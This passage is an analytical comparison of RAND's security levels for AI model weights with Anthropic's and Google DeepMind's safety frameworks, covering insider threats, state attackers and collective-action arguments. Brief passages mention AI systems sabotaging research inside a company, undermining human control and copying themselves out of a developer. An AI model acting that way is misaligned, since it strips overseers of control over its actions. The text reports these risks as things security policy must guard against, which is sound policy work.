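Nevo and colleagues list eight urgent priorities for frontier developers, most of which they thought a company could achieve within about a year if it prioritised them. They include gathering all copies of the weights onto a few controlled systems, cutting the number of people with access, hardening the interfaces to the model, starting insider threat programmes, and hiring outside teams to imitate realistic attackers. These are mostly SL2 and SL3 measures, but the one-year estimate does not extend to the full SL3 benchmark, which requires a great deal more. RAND does not set a date for each level. In mid-2024, according to RAND, frontier developers had not yet fully put the eight priorities in place.

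Confidential computing was also among the eight, and RAND described it as the hardest. The experts overwhelmingly supported it as the next strategic step, and RAND thought a correct implementation was feasible in the near term. In mid-2024, however, the technology was not yet mature enough for production use, so a developer that wanted SL4 depended partly on its hardware suppliers' progress.

RAND considered SL5 out of reach. It did not think anyone could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products and standard methods. The critical measures might take, for example, five years to develop and install, or until about mid-2029 for a developer that started when the report came out. RAND left out solutions that needed novel research or whose feasibility was unknown, so most of the SL5 list is a matter of engineering, money and inconvenience.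 Serving customers from a model without exposing its weights remains unsolved. RAND recommended developing a specialised device for this, which would hold the weights and let only questions and answers through, much as existing hardware modules use cryptographic keys without revealing them. It expected developers would probably need help from the national security community to carry out all of SL5.

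RAND generally advises developers to get one level working well before they spend heavily on the next, because costs rise steeply. But it says a developer that must move up several levels within a few years should identify the higher-level measures that take longest to put in place and start on them at once, while it is still finishing the lower levels.

Experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2, argued over whether SL3 should be a little stricter or looser, and disagreed about the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. At one extreme, some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker, including the best-resourced state, which would make SL4 and SL5 an unnecessary expense. At the other, some thought no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation, which would make SL5 impossible to achieve. RAND's benchmarks lie between these views. Published evidence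 can't do much to settle the disagreement because so few of the relevant attacks become public.

### The limits RAND set

The scheme covers the theft, copying or imitation of weights. It does not cover attackers tampering with a model or knocking it offline, misuse by paying customers, or what a developer should do after a theft. A developer could therefore meet SL5 and still neglect most of what people mean by AI safety.

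RAND also left out the ideas behind the models, though some of its researchers later returned to them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. This knowledge is scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and some of it can leak through a brief chat or a glance at a screen. Nevo and Bradley co-wrote both this paper and the 2024 report.

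RAND described the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and expected to correct them over time. It was concerned that a detailed list can distract an organisation from its particular needs, while a loose one can leave a company insecure even if it follows every instruction. RAND chose to be fairly specific and asked readers to treat the benchmarks as a starting point. A company that departs from a few of them may be reaching the same goal by equally good means, but one that falls short across the whole list probably isn't secure against the attackers in question.

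RAND wrote the levels with safety frameworks in mind. It cites Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's beta framework, says that its levels "align with existing voluntary policies", and offers them as a rough blueprint for developers to use as those policies evolve. RAND also criticized the frameworks for not yet defining concrete plans for security measures. That criticism is fair to OpenAI, whose framework had only a single paragraph on security, but a little harsh on Anthropic, whose 2023 appendix listed measures drawn partly from RAND's own draft.

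RAND did not say which models need which level. In its view, that depends on what a model can do, whether those capabilities threaten national security or competitiveness, and whether people can already get them elsewhere. It acknowledged a lively debate about whether some models need protection at all. A developer that adopts the scale must decide for itself which security level each of its capability thresholds requires.

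## Anthropic's security standards compared with RAND's levels, 2024 to 2026

RAND left developers to decide which security level each dangerous capability requires. Anthropic first answered in RAND's terms in February 2026, and only as a recommendation to the whole industry. It used its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) for its own models. Comparing the two scales means comparing the attackers each level covers and the defences it requires.

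ASL-3 and SL3 share a number only by coincidence, so the number doesn't show whether they are equivalent. Anthropic numbered its levels in 2023, before RAND published a scale, and took the idea from biosafety levels. Its October 2024 announcement, reposted as *Anthropic’s updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, again calls ASLs "Inspired by Biosafety Levels". An ASL depends on how dangerous the model is, whereas RAND's number depends on the attacker's resources. The scales also start in different places, since ASL-1 requires no protection and SL1 requires some.

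### How Anthropic cited RAND in 2024 and 2025

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 15 October 2024, about four and a half months after RAND's final report. Anthropic names the report once, in the ASL-3 security standard, where it promises to align "where appropriate with existing guidance on securing model weights". RAND's report is first in the list of guidance, which also includes advice from government security agencies and several general industry standards.

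This commitment is weak because Anthropic doesn't say which of RAND's five lists of measures it means. A company could follow the SL1 list, decide that the rest was not "appropriate", and still meet the commitment. In 2023 Anthropic had credited RAND's draft with shaping its own measures, but version 2.0 omits this credit. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in effect from 14 May 2025, repeats the sentence on existing guidance unchanged.

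Anthropic had also promised in 2023 to publish a fuller list of its ASL-3 measures once RAND's report was out. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, complained that the list never appeared. In October 2024, Anthropic did put 17 planned controls on its policy updates page, including fake model weights to lure intruders and sweeps of its premises for surveillance equipment. But it called these descriptions "non-binding", and it had promised to list measures already in place. The closest match is Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published a year after RAND's report, which describes some of more than 100 new controls. In explaining how Anthropic followed existing guidance, it names several certifications and federal standards but not RAND.

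### ASL-2 and SL2

Anthropic's and RAND's standards match most closely at the second level. In version 2.0, Anthropic defines ASL-2 security as a system that "can likely thwart most opportunistic attackers". RAND defines SL2 as a system that can likely thwart most OC2 operations, which it calls "professional opportunistic efforts". Anthropic had already promised protection against opportunistic attackers in 2023, but "can likely thwart most" looks like RAND's phrasing.

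The measures are similar too. Anthropic requires security keys for highly sensitive interactions, regular training, strict control of copies of the weights, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and external reviews. RAND lists all five at SL2. Anthropic also calls for an insider risk programme, which RAND doesn't require until SL3. However, Anthropic's description of the programme mentions only tying access to job roles.

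Version 2.0 also removed ASL-2's commitment to protect models against distillation (training an imitation on a model's answers), because Anthropic reasoned that models at this level were not yet dangerous enough to need it. The change brought ASL-2 closer to SL2, since RAND's defences against distillation start only at SL3. However, Anthropic does not specify a budget or time limit for an opportunistic attacker, so although the two levels match in wording and measures, they may not be equally strong.

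### Which attackers ASL-3 covers

At the third level the scales are harder to line up, partly because Anthropic narrowed its standard in May 2025.

| | RAND's SL3 | ASL-3 from October 2024 | ASL-3 from May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals, terrorists, hacktivists and corporate spies | In scope up to about ten professionals, $1 million and several months | In scope, except about ten groups with state-level resources or backing | No change |
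| States | In scope if the operation stays within the same limits | In scope only if the attack is broad and untargeted | No change |
| Employees who cannot get access to systems that process the weights | In scope | In scope | In scope |
| Employees who have such access or can request it | In scope | In scope, except highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state | Out of scope |

The two standards treat state attackers differently because RAND classifies the operation, while Anthropic also considers who is behind it. Suppose an intelligence service gives three hackers two months and $200,000 to break into Anthropic. That operation is within RAND's OC3 limits, so SL3 should stop it, but ASL-3 doesn't cover it because a state-sponsored programme is specifically targeting the company. If a crime syndicate hired the same hackers on the same budget, both standards would cover the attack.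 The difference matters less in practice because a defence that stops the syndicate will usually stop the intelligence service too, unless the service has tools the syndicate lacks.

Anthropic excludes targeted state attacks because it expects testing to confirm that a model at this level would not meaningfully increase a state's ability to do harm. The ASL-3 weapons threshold concerns people with roughly an undergraduate science degree, and states already employ experts. But this reasoning holds only if the stolen copy stays with the state, which could pass the weights on to people with less expertise or lose them to another thief.

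### Insiders with access to the weights

The gap on insiders is wider. In October 2024 Anthropic committed to mitigating "most insider risk" and excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Version 2.2 excludes all "sophisticated" insiders, along with anyone a state has compromised. It counts insiders as sophisticated if they have persistent access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights, regardless of skill. A disgruntled researcher who can't hack but can ask for access therefore counts. RAND puts almost exactly this person in OC3, and SL3 is supposed to stop them.

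The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the 2025 revision. The weapons risk at this level depends on many people using an unguarded model. Anthropic thinks this is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, than through theft. It adds that the employees who could steal a model are relatively few and so don't affect the risk significantly. The danger from automated AI research at this level comes mainly from AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which generally doesn't require stealing weights.

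Anthropic may well be right that a jailbreak is the likelier route, but even if few people could steal the weights, many could end up using them. If a single employee posts the weights online, anyone can download a copy and cheaply train away its refusals. A leak is also harder to reverse than a jailbreak, which a company can patch, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

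It is also unclear how the exclusion applies to people outside Anthropic. The list of attackers in scope refers to "internal employees", but staff at a cloud company that hosts Claude may also be able to access the weights. Anthropic does require partners to have equivalent controls, including protections against insiders.

### The measures behind ASL-3

Anthropic deliberately made the ASL-3 requirements "less prescriptive" in version 2.0 of its policy, so the policy contains few measures to compare with RAND's. The October 2024 plans and the May 2025 activation report are more informative.

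| Measure in RAND's benchmarks | RAND level | What Anthropic has described |
|---|---|---|
| More than one person's approval for sensitive actions | SL3 | Staff who need the weights must use a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval; access then expires |
| Decoys to expose intruders | SL3 | Decoys in use, with fake weights in the 2024 plans |
| Checks on the supply chain | SL3 | Vetted hardware vendors, scans of outside software, signed software builds |
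| Interfaces that make copying difficult | SL3 | Plans for research tools "without direct access to model weights" |
| Central storage on dedicated devices | SL3 | Restricted storage locations, with no mention of dedicated devices |
| NIST SP 800-171 or equivalent | SL3 | Controls that draw on another NIST standard, 800-53 |
| Two independent security layers | SL3 | No number given |
| Limits on output built into the hardware | SL4 | Early limits on outgoing traffic, with no mention of hardware |
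| Confidential computing | SL4 | Not among the measures described |
| Complete isolation from outside networks | SL5 | A step that may "eventually" be necessary |

The first three rows match well. Anthropic requires a second person's approval for any employee who needs the weights, including the insiders it had just excluded from its ASL-3 goal. Its defences against these insiders therefore exceed what its policy requires. This is good for security but less reassuring as a commitment, because Anthropic could relax the control for them and still meet the goal.

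The limits on outgoing traffic are the main overlap with SL4. They slow a thief down, which gives the security team time to notice unusual traffic and block the transfer. Anthropic considers this control more experimental than the others. It says setting the limits was also useful because it had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems.

Anthropic eventually wants to limit outbound data so tightly that a thief would struggle to get the weights out undetected, even after compromising much of its other security. RAND's hardware limits at SL4 are based on a similar assumption that other defenses may be compromised. In 2025 Anthropic's controls were only preliminary, and it did not credit RAND with the idea.

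The empty spaces in the table are weaker evidence than the matches, because Anthropic describes only some of its controls.

### Who checks

For SL3, RAND wants an elite outside team with access to the system's designs and code to attack it. Under the ASL-3 standard in version 2.0, Anthropic must "develop plans" to audit its security. Anthropic expects these plans to include independent checks of its threat analysis, an audit of a sample of its controls, and periodic attacks by "industry-renowned" outside testers. The standard doesn't specify how much access the testers get.

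In the activation report, Anthropic says that outside auditors reviewed an early design of its ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. It also holds several security certifications that required audits. Anthropic doesn't publish what the auditors found or say how close any team of testers came to the weights. It expected the standard to require 5 to 10 per cent of its employees to work in security or related roles, and it reported 5.2 per cent, a figure that could in principle be checked.

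The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether Anthropic has met ASL-3. They share the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on the policy. Anthropic also promised to commission an outside review roughly once a year, but only of whether it had followed its main procedures, "not substantive outcomes". Outsiders can't learn from any of these arrangements which RAND level the company has reached.

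### Is ASL-3 the same as SL3?

Anthropic does not equate its ASL-3 security standard with RAND's SL3 in its 2024 or 2025 policy, or in the ASL-3 activation report. Both cover organised crime and corporate espionage, and both call for a second person's approval, decoys and supply chain checks. Equating them would have been a fair approximation in October 2024, but since May 2025 it has overstated Anthropic's commitment, because SL3 must also stop insiders with access.

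Since May 2025, Anthropic's public ASL-3 commitment has come close to SL3 for outsiders but fallen well short of it for insiders. It is still stronger than SL2, which also leaves out insiders but is meant to stop only a lone professional, while Anthropic promises to stop much stronger groups. Even with its traffic limits, ASL-3 does not reach SL4, because Anthropic excludes the targeted state operations that SL4 is meant to stop.

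### State attackers and the undefined ASL-4

In October 2024 Anthropic said that a model able to accelerate AI research dramatically would probably require security against theft by "state-level adversaries". In version 2.2 it called this the ASL-4 Security Standard and made it the minimum for such a model. It also expected to require ASL-4 for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It never published a list of measures for ASL-4.

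"State-level" could mean either of RAND's top two levels, since SL4 is for a leading state's standard operations and SL5 for its top-priority ones.

A commenter on *The Checklist*, a LessWrong essay about what succeeding at AI safety will involve, argued that AI systems able to speed up AI research more than fivefold must be secure against very well-resourced state attacks, and equated this with SL5 or higher. The essay seemed to assume that a developer wouldn't need such security until ASL-5, which it describes as "broadly superhuman". On that reading, RAND's fifth level would correspond to Anthropic's.

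Anthropic's 2025 policy doesn't fit that reading, because it requires protection against states starting at ASL-4 and says that dramatic acceleration may require stronger protection. But it doesn't settle the commenter's worry. If "state-level" means a state's routine operations, ASL-4 protection is about as strong as SL4, and the most determined attackers could still steal the weights.

### RAND SL4 in version 3.0

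Version 3.0, in effect from 24 February 2026, is the first in which Anthropic names a RAND level by number. It comes in a table that separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends to the whole industry. These are the parts that concern theft:

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | Precautions against "opportunistic theft" of weights |
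| Helping, for example, moderately resourced teams with experts to make new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for more uses | Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" |
| Automating or dramatically accelerating the work of top research teams | Ambitious security research, and central logs that AI checks for threats | Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", and controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

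In the first row, Anthropic's own plan is stricter than its recommendation, because ASL-3 covers more than opportunists. In the second row, the recommendation is stricter. Anthropic thinks the industry would probably need SL4, but its own commitment stays at ASL-3, which at best matches SL3. In the third row, Anthropic promises research into "unprecedented levels of security against the world's best-resourced attackers". Those attackers sound like RAND's OC5, but Anthropic does not promise to stop them. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets goals rather than hard commitments, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had chosen two such research projects and begun work on them.

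Anthropic uses SL4 to describe a degree of protection, without adopting RAND's list of measures. It qualifies the references with "likely" and "roughly", and elsewhere in version 3.0 it calls a specific list of controls for future models "overly rigid". It would prefer developers to argue that their security is sufficient against particular kinds of attacker. SL4 is a convenient shorthand for such an argument because it already refers to a class of attacker.

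SL4 is a surprisingly low choice for automated research. Anthropic wants a strong argument that even people "backed by top-tier states" could not use stolen weights to become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. But SL4 does not have to stop those states' top-priority operations, and a model that could replace the best research teams would obviously be a top priority. Anthropic answers that security should match the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. SL4 might therefore be enough if the leading states had joined such a regime, but otherwise the same reasoning would seem to require SL5.

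### Why Anthropic won't promise SL4 alone

Anthropic's earlier policy had committed it to pausing if it couldn't put the required protections in place. Anthropic justifies separating the columns by arguing that if one developer paused to improve its protections while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, uses a RAND security level as an example of the mitigations this argument affects.

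In a post explaining the change, Anthropic also argues from feasibility, quoting RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security community. This is good evidence that no company can reach SL5 alone, but much weaker evidence about SL4, the level Anthropic recommends, which RAND did not describe as out of reach. A rival's adoption of SL4 wouldn't make the engineering much easier for Anthropic. It would mainly lessen the competitive disadvantage of adopting SL4, so the argument for that level again depends on competition.

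The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the mention of SL4 but objected to the separation. He argued that if the recommendations describe what it would take to keep the world safe, anything less from Anthropic is presumably insufficient "by construction". Anthropic could accept this and reply that doing more on its own wouldn't be sufficient either. But that reply is weaker for theft, because a stolen Anthropic model is dangerous whatever other companies do, unless an equally capable model is already available elsewhere with weaker protection.

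An appendix to version 3.0 sets out two situations in which the industry column can still bind Anthropic. Both involve "highly capable" models, those that reach the automated research threshold. If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong safety argument along the lines of its recommendations. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic promises to match their overall reduction of risk. SL4 is therefore at most a conditional commitment, and Anthropic judges whether the conditions hold.

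Outside these situations, naming SL4 mainly affects what Anthropic discloses. Anthropic promises regular Risk Reports that discuss whether its models have crossed each threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the corresponding recommendations. Having named SL4, it will find it harder to be vague about falling short. Outsiders must review a Risk Report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed significant material from the public version. The reviewers need expertise in testing models for dangerous capabilities and tendencies, but Anthropic doesn't require them to know about information security.

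Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 8 July 2026, still contains both references to SL4, but Anthropic has changed the capabilities that trigger them. The test for new weapons is now whether a model lets a well-resourced team do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The test for research is whether models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or whether AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic's own plan for either capability still doesn't mention a RAND level.

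## Google DeepMind's path from its own levels to RAND's, May 2024 to September 2025

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, put RAND's level numbers into a safety framework almost two years before Anthropic did. Version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* gave rough RAND equivalents for security levels that DeepMind had designed itself. The framework came out on 17 May 2024, thirteen days before RAND announced its final report, so it cited the interim report in a footnote. In February 2025, DeepMind replaced its own levels with RAND's.

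### Version 1.0: levels without triggers

| DeepMind's level | What it requires | RAND equivalent, according to DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Status quo | Industry-standard controls, such as multifactor authentication and basic limits on access | None given |
| 1: Controlled access | Locked-down storage, development models kept apart from those in public use, and a record of each model's origin that nobody can forge | About L3 |
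| 2: Lockdown of unilateral access | Nobody outside the core research team can reach the raw weights alone, except for a business need | About L3 to L4 |
| 3: High-trust developer environments | Developers who still have sole access must work on hardened, tamper-resistant computers that log more of what they do | About L4 |
| 4: Advanced protection | People generally can't access the weights at all, even jointly; the model runs on dedicated hardware with confidential computing | About L5 |

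Most of these steps limit what Google's own staff can do with the weights. RAND's final scale is based on the attacker, but DeepMind mentions attackers only briefly, saying that level 4 should make flaws hard to exploit "even for well-funded adversaries". The RAND equivalents therefore match levels from two different kinds of scale.

These equivalences also seem to overrate DeepMind's levels when compared with RAND's final report. DeepMind's level 1 is supposed to match L3, yet it doesn't stop one person from accessing the weights alone, while RAND's SL3 requires a second person's approval for sensitive actions. Level 4 is supposed to match L5, but RAND already requires its main technical feature, confidential computing, at SL4. DeepMind may have left out measures that Google already had, and RAND may have changed its levels between the two reports.

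The equivalents suggest that RAND already had numbered levels in 2023. DeepMind's footnote cites the working paper that Nevo and colleagues identify as their interim report, and the equivalents DeepMind gives go up to L5, so the interim report probably had a scale with at least five levels. DeepMind may instead have seen a draft of the final report, since RAND was consulting people at frontier AI companies.

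DeepMind did not say when any of its security levels would apply. The framework has seven capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), which cover autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine learning research and development (ML R&D). DeepMind left it to future work to match the CCLs with security levels, as its announcement also said (Google DeepMind, 2024). It came closest to saying when a security level would apply in a separate scale of safeguards for released models, where the second level includes Security Level 2. But DeepMind hadn't tied that scale to the CCLs either.

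DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines model size, data and better algorithms. Under the if-then rule, DeepMind would pause a model's development or release, or add further precautions such as more precise tests, if the model set off a warning before "appropriate" security was ready. Because the framework didn't assign a security level to each threshold, nobody outside the company could tell what "appropriate" meant. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *On DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) that there were "mitigation levels, but we have no mitigation plans".

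### Version 2.0: a RAND level for each threshold

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), dated 4 February 2025, filled the hole. For each threshold it recommends security "generally aligned with" a numbered RAND level, meaning RAND's goals and not its lists of measures. These are the thresholds, with DeepMind's reasons in shortened form:

| Threshold | Recommended level | DeepMind's reason |
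|---|---|---|
| **CBRN uplift 1:** significantly helps people with few resources to cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons | SL2 | Theft and a leak could be highly damaging, but people with few resources are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft |
| **Cyber autonomy 1:** drastically cuts the cost of complete cyberattacks on poorly defended organisations | SL2 | Theft could allow such attacks at scale, but defences may improve too. The net cost of theft is ambiguous, which counts against levels that cost more innovation |
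| **Cyber uplift 1:** cuts the overall cost of high-impact cyberattacks about tenfold | SL2 | Severe attacks on businesses, governments and infrastructure could become much more frequent, but defences may improve here too, and the same point about innovation applies |
| **ML R&D uplift 1:** substantially speeds up AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024 | SL3 | A thief could advance to more powerful models, with lasting effects on society's ability to adapt to AI and govern it |
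| **ML R&D autonomy 1:** fully automates AI research and development at a competitive cost | SL4, which the whole field must adopt | A thief with enough computers could soon get far beyond the other thresholds. This could be catastrophic if there is no effective defence, so the security is worth substantial costs to innovation |

DeepMind presents each level as the minimum that every frontier developer should apply, and says its own security may often exceed that minimum. A general-purpose model can cross several thresholds at once, and the highest of the corresponding levels then applies.

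*Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), a Google DeepMind post published the same day, explains why AI research gets the highest security levels. The company fears that the uncontrolled spread of models that speed up or automate AI development would make it much harder for society to manage the pace of change. A stolen model that is good at hacking helps the thief with hacking, but a thief might use one that can do AI research to build models that are better at hacking, biology and research.

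DeepMind doesn't assign SL5 to any threshold. The reason it gives for SL4 would also support SL5, since a leading state would devote its best people to stealing a model that could lead to catastrophe in the wrong hands, and SL4 isn't meant to stop such operations. DeepMind doesn't explain why it stopped at SL4. It may have thought SL5 too expensive, or agreed with RAND that nobody could yet achieve it, but neither reason would make SL4 sufficient.

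The SL2 recommendations look low compared with version 1.0, whose level 1, the first step above the status quo, was already "approximately" RAND L3. If RAND's numbers meant the same thing in both reports, DeepMind was now recommending less security for bioweapons and hacking capabilities than level 1 would have provided. This didn't break a promise, because version 1.0 had never said which models would get level 1.

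DeepMind also removed the autonomy threshold, which had covered models that could earn resources and use them to run more copies of themselves. It said SL2 would be adequate against people misusing such a model, and moved most of the more advanced risk to a new section on AI systems that deliberately undermine human control. In that section, DeepMind proposes automated monitoring of a model's reasoning but recommends no security level for the weights.

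### What changed in version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) followed on 22 September 2025. It kept SL2 for misuse, SL3 for faster AI research and SL4 for automated research, and still assigned nothing to SL5. DeepMind now wrote "security level 2" instead of "RAND SL 2", but explained in a footnote that its numbers follow RAND's.

It reduced the two cyber thresholds to one and added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The new threshold also gets level 2. DeepMind reasons that the harm would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself, though it calls this threshold exploratory.

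Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, say the company sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that most need rigorous treatment. One of the changes could delay stronger security. In version 2.0, a model crossed the SL3 threshold if it "can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially. In version 3.0, it must already have been used that way. Under a literal reading, a model that could double the pace of research doesn't cross the threshold until somebody uses it to do so, even though it would be just as valuable to a thief before then. But DeepMind sets its warning tests to trigger early and says it may apply safeguards before a model crosses a threshold, so the delay might be small in practice.

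For ML R&D, Google DeepMind says that security should also stop a model from copying itself out of the company. It acknowledges that RAND didn't design its scale for ML R&D risks, but says it uses the scale because it is the most useful reference available. Level 2 "may include" authentication and secure storage, level 3 may add measures to prevent any one person from accessing the weights alone, and level 4 may isolate the weights. The ban on sole access, which version 1.0 introduced in its second step, became an optional example for models that speed up AI research.

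### Could the people who want a bioweapon steal the model?

DeepMind argues for SL2 on CBRN weapons on the grounds that the states and large organisations able to break into Google probably have experts already and would gain least from the model's advice. The people who would gain most, such as a small cell with little scientific training, would struggle to break in. If this is right, security above SL2 would mainly stop thieves whom the model would hardly help.

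The trouble is that the thief and the user needn't be the same person. A criminal gang might steal the weights to extort money from Google and publish them when Google refused to pay. Let $a$ be the chance that a would-be bioterrorist steals the model himself, $s$ the chance that a more capable group steals it, and $r$ the chance that such a group then sells or leaks it. Ignoring the small overlap, the chance that the model reaches him is

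$$a + s \times r.$$

DeepMind's argument shows only that $a$ is small. With invented figures of 1 per cent for $a$, 20 per cent for $s$ and 25 per cent for $r$, the total would be 6 per cent, and five-sixths of it would come from thieves with no interest in biology. SL2 does little to reduce $s$, because RAND meant it to stop a lone professional rather than a syndicate, and it doesn't cover insiders.

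Google DeepMind comes close to recognising the problem when it warns of "the exfiltration and leak" of such a model. A leak is dangerous because it gives the model to people who couldn't have stolen it. But in the next sentence, DeepMind considers only whether those people could steal it themselves. It doesn't answer the objection in either version.

Version 3.0 makes the argument harder to sustain. Google DeepMind widened the threshold from "low-resourced" people to those with low to medium resources, and argued that they are unlikely to be as great a threat as RAND's OC3 groups. But a group can be weaker than OC3 and still be too strong for SL2. SL2 is built to stop OC2, which is one person with about $10,000, while OC3 is ten experienced professionals with about $1 million. A group with "medium" resources could easily fall between the two, as four hackers with $200,000 would.

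In April 2026, according to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, DeepMind raised the framework's security standard for misuse to Security Level 2+, which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Apart from states, these are the thieves most likely to pass a model on.

### Can defenders keep up with a stolen hacking model?

Google DeepMind acknowledges that well-resourced states, which SL2 is not meant to stop, might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks. But it argues that automated defence and "social adaptation" could limit the damage after a theft, so security stronger than SL2 is probably not worthwhile.

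This argument has some merit. A model that can find a flaw in a program can often help fix it, and a large software company's repair reaches millions of customers. But DeepMind says defences against some CBRN threats are difficult to build. The case for SL2 therefore depends on thieves being weak for CBRN and on defenders being strong for cyber, and neither argument would work well in the other domain.

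But version 2.0 was wrong to call the net harm of theft "ambiguous" on these grounds. If Google has a model that is excellent at finding software flaws, defenders can use it through Google's servers whether or not anyone steals it. Theft gives the thief a copy without safeguards. Better defences may reduce the harm from that copy, but the theft doesn't create those defences, so they don't count as a benefit of it. DeepMind could still argue that the remaining harm is too small to justify a higher security level, but neither version estimates that harm.

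Defence is also slow and uneven. Defenders have to find a flaw, then write, test and install a fix, while an attacker needs only one system that hasn't been fixed. The cyber autonomy threshold in version 2.0 concerned organisations "with a limited security posture", which are the least likely to adapt quickly. Google DeepMind said that unskilled individuals can already attack these organisations, but that automation would make such attacks much cheaper. At lower costs, attackers can go after targets that nobody would previously have bothered with.

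### What higher security costs

DeepMind is surely right that strong security slows research down. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, a design for SL5 buildings for running trained models, lists limited connectivity and fixed software among the constraints on their operators. These constraints would frustrate an engineer who wants to try a new version of the software every day.

That evidence concerns SL5, but most of the choices in DeepMind's table are between SL2 and SL3. SL3 adds measures such as a second person's approval, fewer people with access and better checks on suppliers. RAND thought a company could carry out most of the urgent priorities it listed, many of them from SL3, in about a year. DeepMind gives no figure for the cost of any level, so "costs to innovation" could justify stopping at almost any of them.

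The extra cost of SL3 for a particular model may also be lower than it looks. A developer that expects to cross the ML R&D threshold soon must build SL3 systems anyway, and keeping a model with dangerous biological knowledge on those systems costs much less than building them from scratch. The developer is also a poor judge of whether the added security is worth the cost, since much of the harm from a theft would fall on others.

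DeepMind partly answers this criticism in its own table, where it recommends SL4 for automated research despite "substantial innovation costs". It does therefore weigh cost against harm, and the disagreement is over how much weight it gives each.

Version 3.0 also applied the cost argument to AI research. Google DeepMind expects faster research to come from models built into a company's tools and working methods, which would make stolen weights alone less useful to a thief. It sees this as a reason against going beyond level 3 for models that accelerate research. A thief without Google's code and internal tools would indeed get less out of the model than Google does.

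A well-equipped thief, such as a rival laboratory or a state with laboratories of its own, already has tools and researchers to use with a stolen model, and may be able to steal Google's methods too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 routes to a developer's algorithmic insights, six more than RAND counts for weights, and propose a separate scale of five security levels for protecting those insights. It would be hard for a thief to collect all of them and for the developer to guard them all. DeepMind's argument therefore applies best to thieves with no AI programme, who are not the ones most likely to use a stolen model to speed up AI research.

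### When the levels depend on everyone else

In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind said all its recommendations would be effective only if the entire frontier field applied them, and would otherwise be "of limited social utility". It added that its own adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend" on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It called security a "collective-action problem", one where everyone would gain if everyone acted but each has too little reason to act alone.

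The logic is simple if several developers have equally dangerous models, because a thief needs only one of them. Suppose there are five developers, each with a 30 per cent chance of losing its model, and treat the risks as independent. The chance that at least one model gets out is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83.$$

If one developer spends heavily and cuts its own risk to 5 per cent, the total risk falls only to about 77 per cent, compared with about 23 per cent if all five do so. That developer pays the full price of its security but removes only a small part of the total risk, and thieves who give up on it may try the others harder. Mowshowitz had made the same argument about version 1.0, seeing "no real point" in a developer reaching level 3 while others "with similar models" stayed at level 0.

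His phrase "with similar models" matters because, when only one developer has a model of a given kind, the whole field's security depends on that developer. In the same example, cutting its risk from 30 to 5 per cent removes five-sixths of the danger. The condition is therefore weakest for the first developer to automate AI research, which would have a kind of model no rival had and could expect to be the main target. Yet DeepMind emphasises collective action most at this threshold, saying that SL4 "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole".

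A developer that starts early, without waiting for others, protects its own model and can also make it easier for others to follow by showing what works and what it costs. Google DeepMind says the necessary security will take time to build and urges developers to speed up work on common standards. If each developer waits for the rest, that time is lost. Tom Lue, DeepMind's head of governance, seemed to accept a duty to lead when version 2.0 of the framework came out. He said in Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* that a company at the forefront of capabilities had to be at the forefront of safety too. His statement is hard to reconcile with a framework whose adoption "may depend" on what competitors do.

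Version 3.0 dropped the "may depend" sentence, but Google DeepMind can still take other developers' security into account when it decides whether a model's risk is acceptable for further development or release. The security condition is met if the model has the recommended level of security, if Google DeepMind judges its protection adequate for another reason, such as that it matches what other developers give similar models, or if Google DeepMind decides that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

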